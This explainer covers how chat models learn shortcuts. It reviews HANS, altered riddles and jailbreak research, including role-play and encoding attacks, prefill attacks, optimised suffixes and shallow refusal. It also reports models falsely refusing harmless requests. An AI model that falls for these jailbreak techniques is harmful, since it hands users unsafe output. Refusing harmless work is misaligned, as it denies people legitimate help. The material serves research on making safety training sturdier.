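# Hand-written adversarial prompts and the shortcuts they expose in chat models

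## What hand-written adversarial prompts and learned heuristics are

A hand-written adversarial prompt is an input that a person writes in ordinary language to make a chat model go wrong in a predictable way. Chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer many requests using heuristics, which are rules of thumb learned in training. These rules usually give the right response, but they fail when a prompt looks like a familiar case and differs from it in the one respect that matters. For example, a model asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash may recommend walking, as it would for most short trips, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

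Some people write adversarial prompts by hand to make a model answer an easy question wrongly. Others target the model's safety training by trying to make it help with something it should decline or decline something harmless. Both kinds of prompt probe what the model learned, which often differs slightly from what its developers meant to teach.

### How a chat model is made

Training starts with pretraining, in which a developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of web pages, books, code and papers, adjusting the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its models with their data and intermediate versions, so the scale is easy to see. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens weighted towards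 mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. These stages took about 47 days for the larger of their two models, and turning the result into an assistant that reasons step by step took about nine more.

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given an instruction, it continues the instruction like any other passage. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, demonstrates this with a small open model. The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, repeats the prediction exercise on example dialogues that pair an instruction with a good response. OpenAI's early InstructGPT models used roughly 13,000 such examples, all written by people. Developers now often use millions, many of them written by other models.

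After training on example dialogues, the model is trained on preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, used human comparisons between several outputs as a reward signal. Usually, a separate network called the reward model learns to predict which response people would prefer, and further training pushes the chat model towards responses that score well. Some later methods rely less on human raters. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels for harm with feedback from an AI system that works from a short list of written principles. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, an existing open reward model supplies all the scores at this stage, and nobody collects new human judgements. The order of stages also varies. Among the open models that *Represented but misread* (2026) compares, OLMo 2 goes through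 preference training before reinforcement learning, Apertus 1.5 does the reverse, and one branch of OLMo 3 skips the example dialogues.

Safety training uses the same methods. Developers add harmful requests to the example dialogues and pair them with refusals, responses in which the model declines. In the comparisons, they mark the refusal as better than the harmful answer. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training towards the values in a written constitution, with help from crowd workers who choose between responses and test the model adversarially. For some evaluations, the company also used a "helpful-only" version without the harmlessness safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, which suggests that developers cannot cleanly remove a model's tendency to refuse.

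Training favours whatever internal procedure produces the responses in the examples or earns a high score. Nobody writes rules such as "if the request looks like this, respond like that" into the network. A learned heuristic is one of these procedures, a rule of thumb that usually gives the right response. The term describes behaviour, so researchers can infer the rule from the inputs on which a model succeeds and fails, without having to find it spelled out inside the network.

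### Shortcuts and cues

Many learned heuristics are harmless, and some are good rules. A shortcut is a learned heuristic that relies on a cue, which is a feature of the prompt that correlated with the right answer in training but does not make that answer right.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy experiment. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since moons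 are smaller than stars. Nothing in the pictures marks shape as the intended rule. Researchers therefore can't distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution using a test drawn from the same source as the training data. They need to build cases in which the two give different answers.

Language data is full of such cues, which people often add unintentionally. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, examined two large datasets for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. To build the datasets, researchers had shown crowd workers a sentence and asked for three new ones, one of each kind. The workers took shortcuts, such as writing a contradiction by negating something or saying the people in the sentence were asleep. For a sentence that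 might or might not be true, they added a purpose ("to catch a stick", in the example from the workers' own guidelines). No individual item was wrong, but across each dataset some words appeared more often with one label than with the others. As a result, a simple word-counting classifier that never saw the first sentence could label 67% of one dataset, SNLI, correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On the other, MultiNLI, it scored about 53%.

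Safety data can be lopsided in much the same way. The dataset in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) contains harmful requests written as one-sentence commands. Without correction, it would have paired short commands almost only with refusals, and training on it could have rewarded the model for refusing any short command. To prevent this, another model rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones in the same form, keeping the sensitive wording where it still sounded natural.

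### The HANS test

Gururangan and colleagues noticed that workers often seemed to write a sentence that follows logically from the original by deleting words from it. In SNLI, 8.8% of the sentences that follow logically use only words from the first sentence, compared with 0.2% of the others. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models had learned from this pattern to assume that the second sentence follows whenever the first contains all its words.

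The rule gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor", which implies that the actor paid the judge. Swapping the nouns gives "The actor was paid by the judge", which uses the same words but doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge. These examples form a matched pair, two prompts that differ in one fact, chosen so that the right answer changes while the cue stays the same.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs, by writing templates and having a program fill in the nouns and verbs. A suspected rule gave the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. Besides the rule based on shared words in any order, they tested two narrower ones. The first says that any unbroken run of words from the first sentence follows from it, and the second says that any complete grammatical unit does. Under the second rule, "If the actor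 slept, the judge saw the artist" would wrongly imply that the actor slept.

They then tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, the leading model for the task at the time. All four scored high on MultiNLI's test set. On HANS, they were almost always right when the rule gave the right answer, but when it gave the wrong answer, most of their accuracies fell below 10%. Guessing would have gotten about 50% right, so a model that got nearly all of these items wrong must have been following some rule.

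The training data explains much of the result. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in MultiNLI that support the shared-words rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, only the first sentence had a negation, so a model could account for them with a second crude rule about negation and keep the shared-words rule.

BERT could probably tell who did what to whom, even though it scored 0% when subject and object changed places. Earlier work had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling the subject from other nouns. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the model most likely had this information but had not learned from MultiNLI how it bears on inference. Failure on a prompt of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant ability.

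The sentences might also just be hard. Crowd workers got 76% of a HANS sample right, compared with 92% on ordinary MultiNLI, although three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But the crowd workers showed little bias toward either answer, with 75% accuracy where the conclusion followed and 77% where it did not.

Retraining with HANS-like examples, which added about 8% to the original data, fixed most of the errors. But when the researchers left passive sentences whose conclusion does follow out of the added data, the retrained BERT got every one of them wrong. The added data still included many passive sentences whose conclusion does not follow, so the model had plausibly learned to label all passive sentences that way.

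### Wrong answers and misfiring refusals

Unlike HANS, which is designed to elicit wrong answers, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines the attack as submitting a modified version of a request for behaviour the model was trained to avoid, in the hope of an on-topic response to the original. Safety training can also cause false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Barolo warns researchers that a model may match a legitimate question about a sensitive topic to the patterns of its safety training and refuse to answer.

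Wei and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from older adversarial examples, because the older attacks cause mistakes while a jailbreak draws out an unsafe capability. The distinction is fair, since a model that mixes up the judge and the actor harms nobody, whereas a jailbroken answer worries people because it may be accurate.

As tests of what a model has learned, though, the two are very similar. Each checks whether the response depends on the fact that should decide it or on a cue that used to accompany that fact. In HANS, the deciding fact is who paid whom, and the cue is the shared vocabulary. For a refusal, the deciding fact is whether helping would do harm, and the cue may be an alarming word or a familiar kind of phrasing. A writer can test for false refusal by putting the cue in a harmless request, or attempt a jailbreak by removing it from a harmful one.

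The parallel has limits. Some jailbreaks make the user's instructions conflict with the model's safety training, and the model might then recognize the harm and comply anyway, which is a different fault from missing it. The right answer is also less settled, because developers disagree about which requests are harmful, whereas nobody disputes who paid whom.

### Readable prompts and machine-searched strings

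*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) describes an automated search for jailbreaks. A program attached a string of tokens to a harmful request and kept replacing tokens, using calculations inside the model to find replacements that made compliance more likely. The resulting suffixes could look like gibberish. Because the search needs access to these calculations, Zou and colleagues ran it on open models, but the same suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots, with success rates from 2.1% on Claude to as much as 84% on OpenAI's models. The researchers observed that hand-written jailbreaks took a great deal of ingenuity and were brittle in practice.

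The machine search was a clear advance for showing that a defence can break, but it is much less useful for finding out why. A meaningless suffix changes no fact about the request, so nobody can identify which feature wrongly changed the response. A readable prompt has a meaning, so people can agree on the right response before any model sees it. The writer can also name the suspected rule in advance and test it by predicting which prompts will fail and which will not. McCoy and colleagues did this with HANS, and the near-zero scores are persuasive largely because the rule predicted them. Failures on readable prompts also bear on everyday reliability, because ordinary users can stumble on the same wording, whereas hardly anyone types an optimised suffix by accident.

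People who write adversarial prompts by hand test only the rules they happen to think of. Rewording a request also tends to change its length, tone and vocabulary together, so a single failure doesn't show which change caused it. The usual remedy is to write matched pairs of prompts that differ in only one feature, which takes patience.

### The first ChatGPT jailbreaks

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*, a 2022 post reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports that OpenAI admitted the safety features would have "some false negatives and positives for now", and that people broke them in less than a day.

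By 4 December 2022, trying to talk chat models out of their refusals had become a pastime. In *A new AI game*, Willison (2022) proposed opening a chat by asking outright for ideas for crimes, then trying to persuade the model to answer after it refused. Willison noticed that starting with the blunt request made the game harder, because the model uses earlier messages in a chat as context for its later replies. Fictional and hypothetical settings were among the ways to get past the refusal. Users were already calling this "jailbreaking", a term from mobile phones, where it means getting round the maker's restrictions to run unapproved apps. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* described role play as the key to the method.

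OpenAI seems to have responded quickly. Within the first week, at least one popular method had stopped working in its original form, though the post describing the test listed it as only partially patched. Willison suspected that workarounds of this sort could not be fixed at all.

None of this was strictly research. The players shared their successes and had little reason to record failed attempts. In July 2023 Wei and colleagues noted that developers had acknowledged jailbreaks and updated their models against them, but that a systematic analysis was still lacking.

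## Why training leaves shortcuts that a prompt can trigger

Some researchers attribute these failures to training data in which a cue happens to accompany the right answer. Others attribute them to conflicts between the goals that developers train into one model, to the narrow range of safety examples, or to refusal training that mostly changes the first few words of a response. More than one of these explanations can be true, but each implies a different fix, so evidence can count against one without counting against the others.

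### Cues that coincide with labels

A shortcut may be the most accurate rule for the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model to sort requests into harmful and harmless, using 1,000 labelled cases. A model that judges only by whether the wording sounds alarming gets 980 right, or 98%. One that judges by meaning gets 900 right, or 90%, because it sometimes misreads requests. If someone then writes prompts whose wording always misleads, the wording-based model scores 0%, while the meaning-based model still scores 90%, provided the new prompts are no harder to read.

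Giving one model both signals would not help. If their errors are independent, wording and meaning disagree in 116 of the 1,000 cases, and wording is right in 98 of those. The rule with the best training score therefore follows the wording whenever the two disagree, so it also scores 0% on the misleading prompts.

Two changes could remove the advantage of following the wording. The developer could add about 90 cases in which the wording misleads, which would make meaning the better guide. Retraining on HANS-like examples was a remedy of this kind. Alternatively, the model could get better at reading. If it read the meaning correctly in 990 cases, following the wording would no longer be more accurate, even on the same data.

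On this account, changing the training method should help little if the data stay lopsided. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) tested this on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on a dataset that contains shortcuts. The models failed on the more complex questions with either method, and the researchers concluded that the data were the root cause.

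Ordinary test scores should also fail to reveal these shortcuts. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained models on chains of two operations and held back one combination at a time. Accuracy was always between 88% and 94% on the combinations seen in training, but ranged from 28% to 73% on four of the held-back combinations. It was lowest on a combination whose first operation discards information, which let an approximate rule fit the training examples.

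Rebalancing the data is harder than the worked example suggests, because developers can only balance the cues they think to measure. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes a logic dataset in which surface features, such as the number of tokens, correlated with whether a conclusion could be proved. The researchers weakened those correlations but warned that a model might still exploit subtler combinations of features.

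A failure that persisted at the same rate after the training data was rebalanced would count against this explanation, provided the model demonstrably interprets meaning well. So would a cue that misled models despite never accompanying the answer in training.

### Small models that learn to skip a step

How easy a rule is to learn also matters. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) showed this by training small transformers, the type of network behind chat models, on two million synthetic arithmetic chains. Each chain contains a problem such as 2 × 9 − 19, an intermediate step (18 − 19) and an answer. Numbers wrap around after 96, so the answer here is 96, not −1. The researchers replaced numbers at random in a chosen share of the problems and intermediate steps. A model could predict the answer from the intermediate step,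 which takes one operation, or directly from the problem, which takes two.

With errors in 1% of the problems and 10% of the intermediate steps, the model first relied on the intermediate step and got about 90% of answers right. Later in training it switched to calculating directly from the problem, which was the more reliable signal, as in the worked example, and accuracy rose to about 99%. But when errors in the intermediate step were rare enough, models kept using it even though skipping it would have scored slightly better. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple rules. When they made the problems harder, so that skipping the step took more work, models began skipping it only at higher error rates.

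Skipping made the answers more accurate, but the written reasoning no longer determined them, so a reader who checked it would learn little about how the model reached them.

In another experiment, the researchers used problems of the form (a − b) × c, with numbers wrapping around from 37 back to 0, so that some values of c offered a shortcut. If c is 0, the answer is always 0, and if c is 19, it is either 0 or 19. On problems with such values, altering the intermediate step changed the model's predictions less than across the full test set, and the model more often gave a right answer after a wrong step. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that shortcuts encourage skipping. But some of the gap would appear even in a model that used every step, because when c is 0, changing the intermediate step doesn't change the answer. The experiment with errors is therefore better evidence.

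These networks have three layers and handle only arithmetic, so the result may not carry over to chat models, though there is some sign that it does. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on reasoning in language models, describes models that go straight from the subject of a question to the answer without representing the fact that links them. The account would look wrong for chat models if they kept relying on their written steps even when the prompt offered a more reliable route to the answer.

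### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues argued that many jailbreaks create conflicts between a chat model's training goals of continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way.

To test this, the researchers used 32 harmful requests based on red-teaming (authorised testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail) by OpenAI and Anthropic. One attack restricted how the model could phrase its reply, and GPT-4 complied with 25% of the requests. When the researchers reversed the restrictions, it complied with none. In a similar comparison, replacing one phrase with a neutral greeting cut compliance from seven requests (22%) to two (6%). The numbers are small, but the comparisons show that the conflicting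 instruction mattered and that adding text alone did not have the same effect.

Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not fix this problem, because it comes from what training optimises. The method behind InstructGPT rewards preferred responses, but it also penalises the model for moving far from the base model's predictions and includes a term for predicting pretraining text. Safety therefore trades off against the pretraining objective even during safety training. Wei and colleagues add that the same attack principles worked on GPT-4 as on the older GPT-3, although individual prompts needed changes. Developers might have to build in human values from pretraining onwards to solve the problem fully.

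The argument establishes that the goals conflict, but not how often a model will resolve the conflict badly. Developers can give refusal more weight. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the study, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but it also refused a harmless request presented in the same way. Other methods still worked on it, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded. The claim about scale would be doubtful if a larger model, trained with the same objective and the same kind of safety data, resisted these conflicts without refusing more harmless requests.

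### Abilities that safety training does not cover

Wei and colleagues called their other explanation mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form. It then responds as it would to any other instruction.

A larger model can be more vulnerable because it understands more kinds of prompts. When the researchers submitted requests in a text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo usually failed to understand them, and 91% of its responses were neither a refusal nor a relevant answer. GPT-4 could read the encoding and complied with 34% of the requests. Bigger models and more data do not guarantee that safety training will extend to everything a model learns to do, so developers have more to cover with each new ability.

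Wei and colleagues concluded that developers may need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. A weak filter that cannot decode an encoding cannot detect a harmful request written in it. This doesn't quite show that parity is necessary, since a simple filter could block everything it cannot decode, although it would also block some harmless requests. The case for parity would be weaker still if a guard classifier, a separate model that screens prompts or responses, reliably protected a much more capable chat model.

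*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to expect the mismatch. Research on reasoning suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing behaviour more or less likely and adds few new abilities. If safety training works the same way, it makes familiar refusals more likely but leaves the model able to produce harmful answers. This is a reasonable inference from work on reasoning, not a measurement of safety training.

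If this explanation is right, models will fail most on forms that they understand well but that their safety training left out. It would be wrong if refusals carried over to unfamiliar forms as readily as abilities do. The explanation is hard to test on commercial models because outsiders cannot see the safety data, and Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect. Both of their categories are also broad enough to fit almost any jailbreak after the fact, so for a fair test, researchers have to predict which prompts will work before anyone tries them.

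### Refusal in the first few tokens

Chat models often refuse in stock phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave two open models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's 7-billion-parameter chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

The researchers suspected that these openings accounted for most of the models' safety. They took the base versions of both models, which had no safety training, and started each response with a refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Pretraining had already taught the base models that an apology for not helping is seldom followed by help.

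They then compared the probabilities that the base and safety-trained models assigned to each token of a harmful answer. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. Such training can look successful because the probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring the product to zero by making the first token impossible, even if the rest would follow with certainty. If something then gets the response past its opening, the safety training has almost no further effect.

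Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57.0% of the time. Users of a chat website usually cannot write part of the model's response, so these tests are only indirect evidence about hand-written prompts. But a prompt can make a compliant opening more likely, which is how some of the attacks based on competing objectives work.

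To address this, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 256 examples in which a response starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve its other behaviour. Harmful continuations fell to 2.8% after five supplied tokens and 4.5% after 40. The success rate of machine-searched suffixes on the same kind of request fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model remained almost as useful, with its win rate against an older model on ordinary instructions slipping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

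### Why refusal training stays shallow

Qi and colleagues suggested that the example dialogues contain no refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer because nobody naturally writes them. Reinforcement learning doesn't fill this gap. It scores responses the model generates itself, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely gets a penalty for what it would have written after a different opening.

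Young (2026) proved this in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*. Let *h*ₜ be the expected harm of a complete response given its first *t* tokens. The training signal at position *t* is the covariance between *h*ₜ and how the probability of the token there would change with small adjustments to the model. If the opening has already determined whether the response is harmful, *h*ₜ is the same whichever token appears at position *t*, so the covariance is zero and the model learns nothing there. More data or longer training would not help, but an objective that rewards the model for recovering from a bad start would.

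Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose a different mechanism in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest of it fairly well, so training has little left to correct. Their proof assumes that these predictions are almost certain, and it is exact only if the opening fully determines the rest. In the two base models they measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but stayed well short of certainty, so they treat the measurements as approximate support.

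*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) seems to conflict with Young's stronger claim. It compared standard preference training with a version that proceeds in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total, and 2.7 times as much between positions 20 and 100. Young's proof may still hold, because it concerns responses the model generates itself, whereas this kind of preference training uses fixed pairs of responses and gives some signal at every token. Even so, the result suggests that developers can deepen refusal without adopting an entirely new objective.

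### How far deeper training helps

Lyu and colleagues retested the remedy of training models on responses that recover from a harmful start. When the harmful text came at the start, as the remedy assumes, the models still produced harmful content in 3.8% to 20.9% of cases, depending on how much harmful text the researchers supplied. When it came after the response had begun as a refusal, the rate was 18.4% to 34.3%. Training on this second case lowered its rate to between 2.7% and 5.9%. The remedy therefore worked best on the kind of failure in its training examples, much as mismatched generalisation would predict.

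Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found a similar limit. Models with deeper refusal training did better after a short harmful opening, but their refusal rate fell to around 40% when the supplied opening was 500 tokens long. The researchers also inserted the marker that normally starts the assistant's turn partway through a response and read the model's internal state at that point. From that state, a simple classifier could tell harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy, even while the model was complying.

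Such a classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use to make decisions. But inserting the marker also made many models stop and refuse, which suggests that they could use the information in the right circumstances. BERT probably failed on HANS in a similar way, by not using information it had.

Shallow refusal is still common. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 models that anyone can download and found the weakness in all of them. Larger models were generally no safer, though some reasoning models resisted better. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) found that two small models given standard safety fine-tuning still had failure rates of 65% and 43% once the researchers bypassed the opening refusal.

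The form of the training examples seems to matter. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a conversation before deciding whether to refuse. Safety training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods on the same three base models. For Llama-3.1-8B, 34.3% of 420 adversarial prompts drew a harmful response after plain fine-tuning, 6.7% when the examples included reasoning about safety, and 1.2% after preference training, but the preference-trained model also refused 34.4% of a set of harmless requests.

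In the theory-of-mind experiment, by contrast, changing the training method did not make up for bad data. The comparison of methods on refusal is imperfect, because preference training needs a rejected response for each prompt and so used a somewhat different dataset. But the gaps are large enough to suggest that, at least for refusal, the method matters as well as the data.

If shallow alignment explains most jailbreaks, models that can refuse at any point in a response should resist hand-written prompts much better. If these models still comply with a disguised request throughout the response, they more likely failed to recognize the request as harmful, and training them to refuse partway through a response would not fix that.

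## Tests with altered riddles and added cues

An altered riddle is a famous puzzle with a few words changed so that the plain reading becomes the right one. A model that still gives the famous answer has probably followed a shortcut cued by the familiar wording. The riddles are harmless and their answers mostly undisputed, and researchers can use them to study whether a model misses the deciding fact or detects it but gives an answer that contradicts it.

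The GitHub user cpldcpu (2024), in *Misguided Attention*, gathered dozens of altered riddles, many of them suggested by other users. In one, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people who are already dead, and a lever would send it towards a living person. Another asks how to measure exactly 6 litres with a 6-litre jug and a 12-litre jug, and a companion prompt asks for 4 litres, which is impossible with those jugs. According to the introduction, many models mistake such a prompt for the original puzzle and solve that instead. The introduction compares this to the Einstellung effect, the human tendency to apply a practised routine where it no longer fits. The comments beside the prompts are mostly impressions without counts, so the collection is more useful as a source of test items than as evidence of how often models fail.

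### The Riddle Riddle

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, turned the idea into a controlled experiment. They took 30 riddles from the internet and wrote an altered version of each. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so there is no puzzle to solve.

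Nine models answered all 60 riddles ten times each, giving 5,400 responses. Each riddle came in a separate request that asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model graded the responses, and its grades agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 240. The researchers also recruited 100 adults, who each answered three genuine and three altered riddles on paper with no time limit.

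The nine models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, and every model did worse on the altered riddles. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, their answers relied on a trick that the new wording had removed. People got 50.5% of the genuine riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. Over both kinds together, the models scored about 68% and people about 66%, so a single total would have hidden the difference. This is one reason to score the two halves of a pair together.

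The human scores are good evidence that the altered riddles are easy to understand as written, but weaker evidence that people don't take the same shortcut, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle. Someone who has never heard of the horse called Friday has no famous answer to repeat, whereas many of these riddles were probably in the models' training data. People who knew the originals well would make a fairer comparison, and the Einstellung effect suggests that they would do worse.

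The size of the drop also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98.8% on genuine riddles to 30.1% on altered ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, fell only from 81.3% to 61.6%, so the more capable model did much worse on the altered riddles, which were the easier task. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell less than either, from 97.8% to 91.1%.

### Remembering the original

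Fascendini and colleagues suspected that the models were recalling answers to the genuine riddles. To check, they gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle's words and asked it to continue the text word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and Qwen3.5-397B only 3%. All nine models could complete the riddle whose answer is an echo.

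The researchers then compared how well a model remembered a riddle with how well it answered the genuine and altered versions. Each standard deviation increase in recall raised the odds of a right answer by 43% on the genuine riddle and lowered them by 24% on the altered one. This pattern would be expected if models were using a shortcut, because repeating the remembered answer helps only when it still applies. General weakness at riddles would have lowered both scores.

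Memorization can't fully explain the errors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized the same number of riddles almost word for word, yet their scores on the altered versions differed by 61 points. A memorized answer makes the error possible, but a model can still check it against the text and reject it.

One possible difference is reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Fascendini and colleagues state that none of the nine models used it, but they report switching it off only for Qwen3.5-397B and leaving the others on their default settings. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's default included some hidden reasoning, that could help explain its unusual score. This explanation is not strong, since the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, also on its default settings, got only 48.3% of the altered riddles right.

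### When longer reasoning restores the familiar puzzle

Giving models more time to think may help. cpldcpu reported that models improved steadily on the collection, especially after OpenAI's o1 models introduced internal reasoning that could correct earlier mistakes.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Recall*, found a similar advantage. They wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, changing numbers or constraints so that the answer changed too. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of the variants, compared with 29.5% for GPT-4o. It solved 48 that GPT-4o missed and missed three that GPT-4o solved. The gap was smaller between Gemini 2.5 Pro (58.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (48.3%), and between Claude Sonnet 4 (54.4%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (46.3%). The older Claude model also solved 25 variants that the newer one missed. Each comparison is between different models, not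 one model with reasoning switched on and off, so some of the gain may come from other improvements.

*Phantom Recall* also reports that Qwen, one of five small open models in the study, averaged 51 reasoning steps in its wrong answers, compared with 5 for Llama. The researchers take this as a sign that models often digress when their reasoning is long. But Qwen was also the most accurate of the five, and the step counts cover only wrong answers, so they don't show that long reasoning caused the errors.

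Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made the cleaner comparison in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, using models whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off. Their PuzzleTrivial set contains 80 questions based on ten classic puzzles, each altered to make the solution very simple. They gave the models each question 16 times.

| Model | Right with reasoning off | Right with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
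| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

Reasoning mode made three of the four models much worse. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning even with the mode off, so the comparison is between short reasoning and much longer reasoning. But QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on an older Qwen model, scored higher than the ordinary version, at 38.4% compared with 30.2%.

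One altered puzzle is about breeding rabbits, whose numbers in the original follow the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, assumed that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. In another example, the prompt included an explicit statement that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, and the model treated it as a typo.

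To test whether careless reading explained the wrong answers, the researchers used another model to check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt took account of the changed condition. With reasoning on, Qwen3-235B took account of it in 97.4% of attempts but answered only 38.5% of those correctly. With reasoning off, it did so less often (86.2%) but answered 74.2% of those attempts correctly. The long reasoning therefore seems to have made the model more likely to pick up the changed condition, but also more likely to disregard it afterwards.

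Jang and colleagues also measured the share of paragraphs in the reasoning that resembled the solution to the original puzzle more than the solution to the altered version. Accuracy hardly changed until that share reached about 40%, then dropped sharply, so a model can evidently consider the original solution for a while and still discard it. In wrong answers, the share grew as the reasoning went on. But the measure relies on similarity of wording, so it would also count a paragraph that mentions the original solution only to reject it.

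Cutting the reasoning short raised accuracy on altered problems but lowered it on ordinary ones. On altered questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B got 29.6% right with no limit and 51.5% when the researchers forced an answer after 2,000 tokens. On the original questions, the same limit lowered its accuracy from 72.8% to 28.7%. A short limit on every question therefore can't fix the problem, because a model needs to identify which questions are easy.

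### Later results with reasoning on

Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, compared newer models with reasoning on and off, using 100 everyday questions in 20 categories. Most are new trick questions rather than altered classics, and some resemble the car wash question. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%. It helped most with questions about what a speaker means, but it lowered scores in some other categories. GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on simple physics, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20 points on questions about the scope of a word or phrase.

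The percentages make these drops look larger than they are. Tang describes ten runs of each question but also gives a total of 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs. The category percentages fit three runs, or 15 responses per category. A fall of 20 points would then be three responses, and the overall gains would be nine or ten responses out of 300. The results suggest that the large losses on PuzzleTrivial are not typical of newer models on easy questions, but each category has too few responses to show which kinds of questions models answer worse when they reason.

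Other work from late 2026, on different tasks, offers clues about the mechanism. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (August 2026) found that reasoning models beat ordinary chat models on four of six benchmarks but did worse on one that mainly rewards recognising patterns. *From Reasoning Depth to Reasoning Breadth* (2026) asked models to find the word that links several clues. Some models reached the right answer and then replaced it with a related word, such as "Plato" for "Philosophy".

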